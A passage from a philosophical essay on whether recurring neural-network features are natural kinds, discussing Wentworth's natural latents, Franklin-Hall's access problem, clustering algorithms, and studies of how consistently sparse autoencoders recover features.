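John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a different reason to expect recurrence. He proposes that the physical world allows simple summaries that keep most of the information useful for prediction, and that many different kinds of minds will settle on roughly the same ones. His usual example is a gas. The chaotic motion of the molecules soon wipes out nearly all the information about where each one started. Predicting the gas's behavior then requires little more than its energy, its volume and the number of molecules.

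Wentworth makes the idea precise with the notion of a natural latent. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. Suppose the observations come in two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it satisfies two conditions, at least approximately:

- Mediation: once we know $\Lambda$, the parts tell us nothing more about each other, so $P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$.
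- Redundancy: we can recover $\Lambda$ from either part alone, so $\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$.

Suppose a bag holds bent coins, half of which land heads 30 per cent of the time and half 70 per cent. Someone draws one coin and flips it 200 times. Let $X_1$ be the first hundred flips and $X_2$ the second hundred. The type of coin satisfies mediation because, once we know it, the first hundred flips don't help us predict the second. It also very nearly satisfies redundancy, because anyone who sees either hundred flips can tell the type by checking whether most are heads, and will be wrong less than once in ten thousand attempts.

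The type of coin together with the result of the first flip is not a natural latent. It satisfies mediation, but nobody can recover the first flip from the second hundred flips. If we instead divide the data into two parts of a single flip each, neither part reveals the type of coin, and there is no natural latent because no variable satisfies both conditions exactly.

These conditions matter because of a theorem. If two models assign the same probabilities to the observations but use different latents, $\Lambda$ and $\Lambda'$, and both latents are natural, then each latent determines the other. The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once $\Lambda$ is fixed. By redundancy, $\Lambda'$ equals both a function of $X_1$ and a function of $X_2$. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so fixing $\Lambda$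 also fixes $\Lambda'$. The same argument works in reverse. For example, if one person describes our coin by its type and another by its usual result, each can translate the other's description.

None of this shows that the world contains many natural latents. The theorem establishes only what follows if its conditions hold. The hypothesis includes the further claim that they generally do hold for the things people have concepts of, which needs evidence case by case. The theorem also concerns what a model represents, not how it represents it, so it does not predict that matching neurons or directions will recur.

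Where the conditions do hold, they closely resemble philosophers' criteria for natural kinds. Redundancy is like Slater's clique of friends, since part of the cluster is enough to infer the rest. Mediation is like Khalidi's core, because once we know the core, the properties that depend on it are no longer evidence about one another. If dogs form a kind of this sort, that would be a reason for a network trained to predict photographs of dogs and one trained to predict sentences about them to learn similar features, beyond any overlap in their training data.

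### The shared-data objection

A sceptic can accept that networks converge and deny that they are discovering the structure of reality. The argument starts from physics and has four premises:

1. Descriptions of large things do not follow from the laws of small ones alone. To derive thermodynamics from the motion of particles, physicists must choose how finely to group microscopic states. They must also assume that the early universe had very low entropy.
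2. Physics is a patchwork of theories for different scales. The limits that connect them are often singular, meaning that the description changes abruptly at the limit instead of shading into the next one. Representations that work at one scale may therefore not fit together with those that work at another.
3. Nobody observes the world passively. An instrument has to interact with what it measures, and people design and aim instruments according to their theories and interests. Ordinary cameras record the light that human eyes can see, and people keep the pictures they like.
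4. Current models learn from records of this kind, often the same ones, and share a preference for simple solutions. That is enough to explain the convergence researchers have found.

The sceptic concludes that models are converging on the statistical pattern of the human-scale world, as human instruments record it. Networks trained only on quantum simulations or maps of dark matter might converge on something else.

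A defender of convergence can partly dispute the first premise. In the standard treatment of a gas, grouping its states into smaller cells adds a constant to the entropy but doesn't change the differences in entropy, which physicists use to make predictions. Other choices matter more, such as which large-scale quantities to track. But the observer doesn't decide whether the quantities she chooses predict anything.

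The second premise does not rule out natural kinds. Magnus already treats kinds as relative to a domain, and a biologist can discover kinds of cell without a theory that unites cells with quarks. The premise does count against the strongest form of the Platonic hypothesis, that all data lead to one representation. Someone might reply that a large enough model trained on every dataset at once, from satellite images to protein structures, would find a single representation. The sceptic answers that those datasets would still record the world as people have measured it, and that more data would not unite separate theories.

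The best reply to the remaining premises is that shared data and structure in the world are sometimes compatible explanations. People choose which cars to photograph, but a car seen from the side shows two round wheels below its windows regardless of their choice. Facts about cars may reach both a vision model and a language model through human records. The sceptic can grant this and still insist that human selection determines which facts reach the models. The remaining disagreement is about how far the convergence extends, and experiments could help to settle it. Researchers could train one network on pictures that people chose to post and another on pictures from cameras that fire at random times. Features that appeared in both networks would depend less on human taste, though they would still depend on cameras.

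Some researchers hope that convergence will make it easier to align AI systems, that is, to make them act as people intend. If every capable system ends up with human-like concepts, interpretability researchers could use the same concepts to interpret each system's internal states, and might even find a representation of human values already there. The sceptic's argument implies that convergence alone doesn't guarantee either benefit. Present models may well have familiar concepts because they learn from human records, so if companies changed how they train models, the concepts might change too. And even if a system did represent human values accurately, someone would still have to make it act on them.

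### Common descent and convergent evolution

Biologists distinguish between similarities inherited from a common ancestor and similarities that evolved separately. The similarity between human and trout eyes is inherited. Octopus eyes evolved separately, but they also have a lens that focuses light onto a retina, because that is a good way to form an image.

Common descent lets a biologist predict even useless details, but only within one lineage. In every vertebrate, for example, the nerve fibres of the eye run in front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which causes a blind spot. Someone who discovers the blind spot in people can therefore expect one in trout. An octopus has no blind spot, because its eye evolved separately and the fibres run behind the retina. Convergent evolution allows predictions across lineages, but mainly about properties that serve a shared function, such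 as seeing.

Features that recur only because networks learned from the same data are in some ways like vertebrate eyes, which are similar because of common ancestry. If many horse pictures in a popular dataset had the same photographer's name in the corner, horse detectors in many networks might respond to the name. A researcher who found this in one network could safely predict it in others trained on the same dataset, but not in a network trained on a different one. If horse detectors from independent datasets also responded to manes and long legs, that similarity would be closer to convergent evolution.

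The comparison with descent is imperfect because a network that starts from random weights inherits no parts from other networks. It has to learn its own horse detector, even if it trains on the same pictures as another network. Fine-tuned models fit the comparison much better because they start with the weights of an existing model.

Accounts of natural kinds differ on whether the detectors that respond to the name form one kind. Boyd could accept them as a kind, since the dataset causes each new network to acquire the same cluster of properties. On Slater's account, the cluster is stable for someone who studies networks trained on that dataset, but not for someone who wants to generalise to other data. Khalidi would ask for more, because the dataset is outside the detectors. Researchers would have to find a core property within the detectors that produces their other shared properties.

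Common descent also reduces the number of independent cases of recurrence. More than a thousand species of bat can fly, but biologists count this as one origin of flight because bats inherited the ability from a common ancestor. Similarly, twenty language models trained on Common Crawl are not twenty independent tests of whether the world makes a feature recur. A match between two networks trained on separately collected data would be better evidence that it does than a match among all twenty.

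## The access problem

Researchers found curve detectors in several networks, but they had chosen to look for them and to treat those neurons as one class. Someone who believes in natural kinds thinks that such a choice can be right or wrong. But if people don't decide which classes are natural, we need an explanation of how they could know that they had chosen correctly. This is the access problem, and it arises for every science that claims to have discovered kinds.

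### An argument against realism about kinds

In *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*, Franklin-Hall (2014) turns the access problem into an argument against realism. She defines realism about kinds as the view that there are at least some mind-independent facts about which kinds are natural. This definition allows for kinds whose members people make, such as particles that exist only in colliders, as long as their being a kind doesn't depend on anyone's interests or concepts.

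On Franklin-Hall's definition, a theory of kinds can fail to be realist in two ways. It may mention people in its account of what kinds are, for example by saying that kinds are the classes that best serve human purposes. Or it may leave people out of that account but still depend on them for its correctness. She would call someone an anti-realist if they held that kinds are clusters of properties that some mechanism keeps together, but thought this theory was right only because it suits the way humans reason.

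Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Which classes are natural kinds does not depend on inquirers in any way.
2. Inquirers learn which classes are natural mainly from the categories of successful sciences.
3. Those categories depend partly on what scientists want to predict and explain.
4. If scientists had wanted to predict and explain other things, they would therefore have used other categories, while the natural kinds would have stayed the same.
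5. So unless something explains why scientists came to have the right interests, it is a coincidence that their categories match the natural kinds.
6. Realists have no good explanation of this.
7. Realists must therefore put the match down to luck, or doubt that there is one.

Franklin-Hall avoids the conclusion by rejecting the first premise. Most of her evidence supports the third premise, which she calls the category influence hypothesis. Ecologists sort animals into predators and prey, while evolutionary biologists sort the same animals by descent. Robin Hendry, a philosopher of chemistry, has suggested that if early chemists had cared more about the speed of reactions, they might have defined the elements by atomic weight as well as atomic number. Ordinary hydrogen and deuterium, its heavier form, might then have been two elements. Someone who cared only about what materials do in a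 centrifuge would sort them by density. Franklin-Hall also argues more generally that things differ in countless respects, so anyone who groups them has to treat some respects as more important than others.

Franklin-Hall asks realists only to explain, assuming realism is true, why scientific categories match the kinds. They do not have to prove that the categories match. That would take a separate way of finding out what the kinds are, and nobody has one.

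She admits that she can't say how much luck realists need. Ten objects can form 1,023 different groups, and a hundred objects can form more than $10^{30}$, but nearly all of these groups are useless for prediction and no scientist would consider them. The argument has force because several useful classifications remain after we discard these.

### Progress without realism

Anti-realists also have a problem: they must explain how classifications improve. Biologists seem to have corrected a mistake when they adopted Darwin's view that species belong together because of common descent. Chemists seem to have done the same when they adopted Mendeleev's periodic table, and not just because they knew more about how the substances behave. Realists can say that the new categories match the natural kinds better than the old ones. If kinds were chosen arbitrarily, a new classification would be no better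 than the one it replaced.

Franklin-Hall thinks this objection defeats only the crudest anti-realism, on which the natural kinds are whatever people believe them to be. On other versions, people can be wrong in several ways. They can have the facts wrong. Doctors once believed that childlessness caused delusions, insomnia and shortness of breath in women, and they stopped classifying hysteria as a disease when they learned that it did not. People can also misjudge which categories serve their aims. A biologist might classify animals by body shape because it explains swimming and flight so well, then find that ancestry explains much more. Philosophers can also be wrong about which theory of kinds fits their own commitments.

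Interpretability researchers made a similar correction when they found that many neurons were polysemantic and began studying directions instead. Anti-realists can call this progress just as realists can.

### Categorical bottlenecks

Franklin-Hall develops her theory by correcting simpler ones. Suppose that natural kinds are the classes that best serve whatever aims people have. If everyone's only aim were to pick out three particular ceiling fans and a certain geranium, those four things would form a natural kind, which is absurd. Counting only the aims of prediction and explanation would avoid this result, but scientists might have had unusual aims of that sort too. Tooth wear can depend on where an animal lives, so an animal's teeth may be worn more like those of a different species nearby than like those of its own species elsewhere. If zoologists had studied only tooth wear, they would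 have had little use for grouping animals by species.

Her solution is to consider a wide range of inquirers. A natural kind corresponds to a categorical bottleneck, a category that serves both actual scientists and most of their neighbours, who are possible inquirers with somewhat different aims and mental capacities from ours. The category has to serve most of these neighbours well, but it need not be the best one for each of them. It is a bottleneck in the sense that inquirers' different purposes lead to the same category.

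Whether such categories exist depends on the world, and Franklin-Hall identifies two features of the world that produce them. First, properties tend to cluster, so inquirers who care about different properties of cats will often still find "cat" useful. Second, some parts have many uses. Neurons in the brains of seals and the nerve clusters of snails differ in countless ways, but they all release chemical signals when they receive such signals from other cells. That ability helps to explain many kinds of behaviour, so scientists who study different behaviours will all need the category "neuron".

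The zoologist who studies only tooth wear might group a sheep from a sandy pasture with the goat beside it rather than with a sheep from a soft meadow, and her predictions about their teeth would be excellent. On the bottleneck theory, she makes no mistake in her own work, but her class of animals with sandy diets is not a natural kind if few other inquirers need it. Species remain natural kinds because someone who studies disease, breeding or behaviour will usually need them. This seems right, and it requires no fact about kinds beyond what the various inquirers could find useful.

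The result changes if everyone resembles the zoologist. Franklin-Hall counts neighbours by their distance from actual inquirers, and the neighbours of a community devoted to tooth wear might be people who care about soil, diet and enamel. Species could then stop being natural kinds even though no animal had changed. Franklin-Hall accepts that a large enough change in human interests could alter the kinds, and claims only that smaller changes usually won't. She also accepts that people decide how to measure the distance between inquirers and how close someone must be to count as a neighbour. Two philosophers who measured it differently could disagree about whether a class was natural, and on her theory facts about the world alone could not determine who was right.

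Franklin-Hall still has to explain how people know the kinds. She can't say that scientists' present interests determine both the categories and the kinds, because she designed her theory to make kinds less dependent on those interests. She answers that the theory is correct because it is the one people would endorse after reflecting on their commitments about kinds and removing the inconsistencies. Working out those commitments may be difficult, but it doesn't require a lucky match with something outside us. She values categories that will remain useful as scientific interests change, but admits that someone who wanted to steer future scientists towards particular questions might reasonably prefer a different theory.

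A realist could adopt most of this. Franklin-Hall explains bottlenecks by the way causes are arranged in the world, and she takes no position on whether that arrangement is independent of us. The realist could say that the arrangement makes a class natural, and that usefulness to many inquirers is merely how we detect it. Franklin-Hall would ask why philosophers were lucky enough to pick the right arrangement as the mark of a natural kind. The realist can reply that this choice only settles what the words "natural kind" mean, which takes no luck. By her definition, a realist who says this has given up realism. But the remaining dispute is about who gets to use the word "realism", since both sides would agree that people don't decide which properties go together.

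### Replies from realists

The most obvious realist reply is that bad categories lead to false predictions. Someone who judged which mushrooms were safe to eat by the day of the week she picked them would soon be ill. When a classification keeps yielding correct predictions, the best explanation seems to be that it matches something in the world.

Franklin-Hall answers that success can't show that scientists have the right interests, because people with other interests would succeed too. She imagines two scientists who both do well by their own standards. One wants to know every detail of everything and puts each object in a class of its own. The other cares only about the broadest patterns and uses far coarser categories than ours.

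The scientist who loves detail is a weak example, since a class with one member can't support inferences from some members to others. The scientist who loves broad patterns is harder to dismiss. A realist might accept her categories as well as ours, because Franklin-Hall's definition of realism allows for many overlapping kinds. Predators could then be one natural kind and lions another. Finding a kind would take less luck, since many different interests would lead to one, but it would also be less of an achievement. A pluralist can say that a catalogue of network features lists natural kinds, but must add that very different catalogues may do so too.

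Realists could also look for something that shaped both our interests and the kinds. Natural selection is a candidate for everyday categories, because animals that can't tell food from poison tend to leave fewer offspring. It is a much less plausible explanation of why physicists became interested in quarks. Franklin-Hall objects that scientific interests come from a mixture of sources, including curiosity, practical needs and habits of perception, and that it would be astonishing if the deep structure of the universe had aligned them all with the natural kinds.

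Boyd gives a more detailed answer with his accommodation thesis, that prediction and explanation succeed only when people fit their categories to the causal structure of the world. He argues that because any body of data is compatible with countless theories, scientists test only the few that seem plausible, and they judge plausibility by their background theories. If those background theories were badly wrong, this procedure would regularly exclude the truth. Because the procedure works well, Boyd concludes that the background theories are approximately true, even in what they imply about unobservable things. New evidence then leads scientists to revise the theories, and with them the categories.

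This explains how scientists could improve their categories without comparing them directly with the natural kinds. An early chemist needed only a rough idea of acids to begin experiments that led to a better one. Boyd grants that an empiricist could accept nearly all of the argument and say only that background theories record which predictions have worked before. But neither Boyd's version nor the empiricist's explains why scientists asked the right questions in the first place. A chemist who cared only about density could also have used trial and error to improve her categories for predicting what floats.

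Boyd can reply that kinds are always kinds for some field of inquiry, so there is no further fact about which questions are the right ones. Franklin-Hall notes that this reply solves the access problem by making kinds depend partly on human projects, and therefore counts as anti-realism. Chakravartty (2022), in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, draws a similar conclusion about the many recent theories that put human interests at the centre. He finds this emphasis defensible but argues that it fits conventionalism rather than traditional realism about kinds. Brigandt, in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'*, would give up the search for a general theory. He proposes studying each kind together with the aims, including ethical and political ones, that lead people to refer to it.

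Khalidi's defence of realism is more modest than Boyd's. He holds that we should presume that the categories of established sciences correspond to natural kinds, unless we find evidence against a particular category. The presumption makes sense because scientists revise their categories when predictions fail, while people who write tax codes have less reason to do so. This defence is a good answer to someone who demands certainty before calling anything a kind, but it doesn't answer Franklin-Hall, who wants to know why the presumption should be correct. It also offers little support to interpretability researchers, whose categories are only a few years old and who have already replaced some of them.

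### Validating a marker

Measurement raises a related problem. Suppose a researcher identifies curve detectors by how strongly neurons respond to a set of test images. To check this test, she needs to know which neurons are curve detectors. But if the test is her only way of finding them, she has nothing to check it against. In general, scientists identify a kind by its markers, but to tell whether something is a marker, they must already be able to identify the kind.

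Psychologists discuss this problem in terms of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the theoretical property it is said to measure. If a psychologist defines intelligence as whatever an IQ test measures, the claim that the test measures intelligence is true by definition and therefore empty. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed instead that a theoretical property gets its meaning from a network of laws connecting it to other properties, and that at least some of these laws must involve things people can observe. A theory of intelligence might predict that people with high scores learn unfamiliar skills faster, that their scores change little from year to year, and that extra sleep raises scores only slightly. If these predictions come true, they support both the test and the theory.

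When a prediction fails, it may be unclear whether to blame the test, the theory or the experiment. Psychologists then have to make further predictions to find out. Several markers may also agree because they share a defect. For example, two anxiety questionnaires may agree because both also measure how willing people are to complain. The method therefore works best when the markers have little in common apart from the property they are supposed to measure.

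The history of the thermometer shows how scientists can make progress before they have a good theory. Hasok Chang describes the difficulty in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To read the temperature $T$ from the volume $V$ of some mercury, one needs to know the function $f$ in

$$T = f(V).$$

Discovering $f$ by experiment requires measuring both $V$ and $T$, but measuring $T$ requires a thermometer. Early thermometer makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the interval evenly, which assumes that the liquid inside expands evenly. This can't be true of every liquid, since when a mercury thermometer made this way shows 50 degrees, an alcohol one shows about 44 and a water one about 26.

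In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to compare thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He assumed only that a thing has one temperature at a time, so good thermometers of the same type should agree. Mercury thermometers made with different sorts of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air of different densities. This gave him reason to trust air over mercury, but it did not prove that air expanded evenly, since all the air thermometers might have been wrong in the same way. Lord Kelvin later defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, which gave physicists another standard for correcting gas thermometers.

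Chang calls this pattern epistemic iteration. People began with the feeling of hot and cold, used it to accept the first crude instruments, and then used the instruments to correct it. At each stage they started from a standard they knew to be imperfect and used it to build a better one. They escaped the circle because they could use the later standard to correct the earlier one.

Nicholas Shea, partly in work with Tim Bayne, has proposed a similar procedure for consciousness. Researchers usually identify conscious states by asking people about them, but they can't do this with infants, animals or patients who can't communicate. With the natural-kind method, they start from clear cases and look for other properties that distinguish conscious states from unconscious ones, such as abilities that people show only when they are aware of a stimulus. If many such properties occur together and a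 common cause seems to explain why, that is evidence of a natural kind. Researchers can then use the cluster as evidence about people who can't report anything, and to identify any of the original markers that were unreliable.

Shea and Bayne apply the method to patients in a vegetative state. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues asked a woman with that diagnosis to imagine playing tennis. Her brain activity resembled that of healthy volunteers who followed the same instruction. If following instructions in this way belongs to the cluster, her brain activity is evidence that she was conscious, although she failed the usual test. Researchers might also find two clusters instead of one, or none, and would then have reason to doubt that consciousness is a single kind.

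All three answers also apply to the researcher with her test images. She could start with neurons that respond strongly to photographs of curves, then check whether they also respond to drawings of curves, receive similar patterns of weights from line detectors and contribute to later detectors of circles. If these properties usually occur together, she might count a neuron as a curve detector even if it responds weakly to photographs, as long as it has all the other properties. She might also exclude a neuron that responds strongly only because the curved objects in her photographs were mostly orange.

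This would show that she was measuring something stable, but it would not answer Franklin-Hall's question. Validation starts with a property that someone already wants to measure. Walkers care about how cold they will feel, which depends on the wind as well as the temperature, and meteorologists have developed a wind-chill index for them. Its makers can check it for consistency and correct its errors, as physicists did with the thermometer, but they would not learn from this whether temperature or wind chill was the natural quantity.

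### What reading every weight settles

Neuroscientists can record from only a small fraction of the cells in a human brain and have few ways to alter those cells safely. Researchers who have a neural network's files can read every weight, change any of them and run the same input again. They don't have to infer a hidden mechanism from its outward signs, as Regnault's contemporaries did. When a proposed marker fails to predict the effect of an intervention, they can repeat the test as often as they like and rule out many of the faults that would confuse a psychologist.

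This access doesn't settle which division into parts is correct. Consider a small network that scores job applicants. It has two inputs, an exam result $x_1$ and the applicant's age $x_2$. Two hidden units compute

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_1 - x_2,$$

and the output is $y = h_1 + h_2$. The network has six weights, and we know them all.

We can describe the network by its units: $h_1$ computes the sum of exam result and age, $h_2$ computes the difference, and the output adds them. We can also describe it by directions. The direction $h_1 + h_2$ carries $2x_1$, twice the exam result, and the direction $h_1 - h_2$ carries $2x_2$, twice the age. The output depends only on the exam direction. Both descriptions are true and follow from the same six weights.

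Which description is better depends on what someone wants to know. An auditor who wants to find out whether the score depends on age will prefer the directions. If she replaces both hidden values with their average, she erases the age direction, and the score doesn't change. An engineer who worries about faulty chips will prefer the units. If the first unit fails and always returns zero, the score becomes $x_1 - x_2$, and older applicants get lower scores. Each could use the other's description, but a failing unit disturbs both directions at once, and both units contain information about age, with effects on the score that happen to cancel.

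The auditor and the engineer agree on every weight and every output, so it is hard to see what further experiment could show that one of their divisions is real and the other merely convenient, as a realist might insist. The pluralist realist and the anti-realist can both accept the two divisions and ask which classes of parts are useful across many networks.

The bottleneck theory suggests a practical way to pursue that question: test a proposed class of features on people with different aims. An auditor wants to know why a network gave a certain answer, an engineer wants to know what will break, and someone who compresses models wants to know what she can remove. If the category "curve detector" helped all of them make better predictions, it would have a stronger claim to be natural than a category that helped only one. Curve detectors are a promising candidate because later parts of the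 network use them to detect both circles and spirals, much as nervous systems use neurons for many purposes. A direction useful only for making a company's chatbot more polite would be a poor candidate.

Agreement among interpretability researchers is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them have similar aims. They often want to make AI systems safer, and they prefer features that people can describe in words. If Franklin-Hall's argument is right, such preferences will influence their categories. Agreement with a chip engineer who had no interest in human concepts would be stronger evidence.

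### Whether clustering algorithms can identify kinds

If human interests influence how people classify, one alternative might be to use a clustering algorithm, which sorts data into groups without being given labels. In 2023, the philosophers David Watson and Tom Sterkenburg debated whether such algorithms can find natural kinds. Mollema (2024) examines their exchange in *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds*. Watson claimed that people learn to identify natural kinds "via clustering algorithms, or something very much like them". He meant this to cover human thought as well as computers, on the view that the computation matters and the material that carries it out does not.

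In $k$-means, a popular clustering algorithm, the user chooses the number of groups, $k$, and the algorithm looks for the grouping that minimizes the sum of squared distances between the points and their group's average. Hierarchical clustering produces groups within groups, and the user decides where to stop. With photographs of pets, it might separate cats from dogs at one level and breeds at the next. Watson thought both levels could be right, as answers to different questions. He thought there may be kinds that no algorithm could compute, so he did not claim that kinds are simply whatever an ideal clustering algorithm would find.

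Sterkenburg objected that the user makes the important choices before the algorithm starts, by deciding what counts as one item of data and how to measure the distance between items. If the measure of distance is natural, the algorithm may well return natural groups, but mainly because the user chose that measure.

A small example shows how much depends on the measure. Suppose we record two properties of four units in a network, namely how strongly each responds to curves and how much accuracy falls when we remove it:

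| Unit | Response to curves | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 2 |

If we ask $k$-means for two groups, it puts A with B and C with D, because the sum of squared distances is then 1, compared with 4 if we put A with C and B with D. So the algorithm sorts the units by their importance to accuracy. Now suppose we record the response to curves on a finer scale, so that every 1 in that column becomes 3. The first grouping then has a sum of 9, while the second still has 4, so the algorithm sorts the units by their response to curves instead. The network hasn't changed, and nothing in it determines how much response to curves is equivalent to a given loss of accuracy.

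Sterkenburg's other objection was that clustering has no agreed standard of success. An algorithm that learns to label photographs can be right or wrong about each label, but there are no correct labels to compare clusters with. He cited a 2002 theorem by Jon Kleinberg, who considered three conditions that seem reasonable for any clustering method. Multiplying all the distances between points by the same number should not change the groups. Some set of distances should produce each possible grouping. And if points in the same group move closer together while points in different groups move further apart, the groups should stay the same. Kleinberg proved that no method satisfies all three. A method that fixes the number of groups in advance, for example, violates the second.

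According to Mollema, Watson replied that the choice of distance is part of the algorithm. He argued that if we excluded every choice people make before or after the calculation, hardly anything would be left of the notion of an algorithm. He also proposed that good clusters should be stable, meaning that they reappear when someone repeats the analysis on different samples of the data, and that they should generalise to new data. He held that clustering, or something like it, is an essential part of any attempt to identify natural kinds.

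Watson's claim is more cautious than it may appear. *Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, a short comment on the debate, takes Watson to mean that some clustering algorithms can identify some natural kinds. Its author jokes about hoping to use the right algorithms, but the concern is serious, because a researcher with a particular set of clusters needs to know whether they correspond to natural kinds.

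Mollema criticises both sides. He thinks Sterkenburg asks for too much, since a method with no mathematical guarantee can still help scientists approximate natural kinds, and whether it has done so is an empirical question. He objects that Watson's phrase "something very much like them" could cover almost any process by which people classify things. He also doubts that everyday language divides the world into natural kinds as neatly as Watson's comparison requires.

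Watson includes the choice of distance in the algorithm, but this does not remove the access problem. Someone still has to explain why a person chose a distance that leads to natural kinds, and that person's interests probably influenced the choice. Stability doesn't solve the problem either, because in the example with four units, both groupings could reappear in every new sample, each under its own scale.

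Clustering is more useful for proposing groups that researchers can then test in other ways. In cancer research, scientists use an algorithm to group tumours by gene activity, then compare how long the patients in each group survive. The algorithm has no information about survival, so a large difference between the groups suggests that the tumours in each group share more than the properties used to form it. An interpretability researcher could likewise cluster units by their responses alone, then check whether a unit's cluster predicts the effect of removing that unit. She would also need to try other measures of distance, because a different grouping might predict the effects just as well.

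## Whether dictionary features belong to the network or to the method

Engineers train sparse autoencoders to rebuild a network's activations accurately from a few dictionary entries. An entry could therefore appear because it lowers the training loss, whether or not the network uses anything like it. Similarly, the groups that a clustering algorithm finds depend on the distance measure its user chose.

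### Four coloured shapes

Suppose a network sees only red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. It represents each object as the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for its colour and one for its shape. The activation for a red square is $r+s$, which has length $\sqrt2$.

Two dictionaries with four entries each can reconstruct every object perfectly. The attribute dictionary contains red, blue, square and circle. It rebuilds a red square from two entries, each with a coefficient of 1, so the coefficients add up to 2. The object dictionary has one entry for each object, scaled to length one, such as $(r+s)/\sqrt2$ for a red square. It rebuilds a red square from that entry alone, with a coefficient of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. Only the sparsity penalty separates the two dictionaries, and it is lower for the object dictionary. Training therefore favours whole objects, although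 the network built each one from a colour and a shape.

The result also depends on the size of the dictionary. Ten colours and ten shapes make 20 attributes and 100 objects. A dictionary of 20 attributes can rebuild all the objects, while a dictionary of 20 objects has no entry for the other 80. A dictionary of 100 entries has room for every object, and the penalty again favours objects. So the same network could yield attributes in a small dictionary and objects in a large one. In the extreme case, a dictionary with a separate entry for every training example would be perfectly accurate and as sparse as possible, but it would only list the data.

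The object entries would look excellent on inspection. The blue-square entry is active only on blue squares and is easy to describe. But if later layers read colour separately from shape, a researcher who knows the direction for blue can predict what those layers will do with a blue triangle's colour much better than one who knows only the blue-square entry.

### The same data with different seeds

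If dictionary entries come from the network, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small public language model. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 entries, on activations from the same 8 billion tokens of text in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed.

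Each entry has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which the autoencoder adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the entries of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of the entries were shared. In dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. The similarities fell into a high group and a low group, which makes the threshold less arbitrary.

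They then trained seven more autoencoders on the Pythia layer. On average, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's entries had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every entry had the same 42 per cent chance of having a counterpart in each other dictionary, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight ($0.58^8\approx0.013$). Some entries must therefore recur almost every time and others almost never. The entries that recur often are much better candidates for membership in a natural kind than the dictionary as a whole.

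Some entries that don't recur are still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. An automatically written description of it scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting when it would be active, but the entry paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. However, entries that recurred more often tended to have better descriptions.

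A realist might say that the network may have far more features than a dictionary has room for, and that each run picks a different selection. If so, the share of entries unique to one dictionary should approach zero as researchers add more runs. The share fell slowly, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, though nine runs are not many to extrapolate from. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between dictionaries to the training objective, which has many local optima (solutions that no small adjustment improves). They regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of the features the model truly uses.

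Agreement also depends on the autoencoder. Larger dictionaries agreed less, and longer training increased agreement. Autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty agreed more than those that keep the $k$ largest coefficients. Earlier studies of the older design, using smaller dictionaries, had reported over 90 per cent agreement on GPT-2.

High agreement between dictionaries can be an artefact of how they were trained. Another team matched dictionary entries between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of autoencoders called Gemma Scope. Paulo and Belrose learned from the collection's makers that every autoencoder in it had started from the same seed, and they think the matches probably depended on this.

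### Splitting and absorption

Dictionaries of different sizes differ in more systematic ways. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an entry for base64, a code that writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger dictionary, three entries replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting. A realist can accept it if the smaller classes fit neatly inside the larger one, as species fit inside a genus.

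Absorption is harder to accept. Paulo and Belrose describe a case from Chanin and colleagues in which a dictionary has a general entry for words that start with L and a specific one for the token "lion". The general entry may then fail to activate on "lion".

The reason is the same as for the coloured shapes. Suppose the activation for "lion" is the sum of a unit vector for starting with L and a perpendicular unit vector for everything else about lions. The penalty is 2 if the dictionary uses both entries, but 1.41 if it uses a single "lion" entry that combines them. The penalty therefore favours a "lion" entry that includes the first letter. A researcher who took the general entry to be the network's class of L-words would find a strange exception for "lion" and might look for its cause in the network, although the autoencoder created it. A dictionary without a separate "lion" entry would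 have no such exception, so the boundaries of the class depend partly on which words get their own entries.

Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption explains most of the disagreement between seeds. Longer training tends to increase absorption, but in their experiments it made the dictionaries agree more.

### The search for canonical units

Leask and colleagues asked whether a large enough dictionary would contain the network's fundamental parts. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. An atomic unit does not break down into smaller ones.

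To test for completeness, they trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. An entry that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary had missed, while one that made it worse duplicated information already there. Entries with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary usually improved the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". The reconstruction error fell with every increase in size, from 2.72 to 1.14, so none of the dictionaries looked complete.

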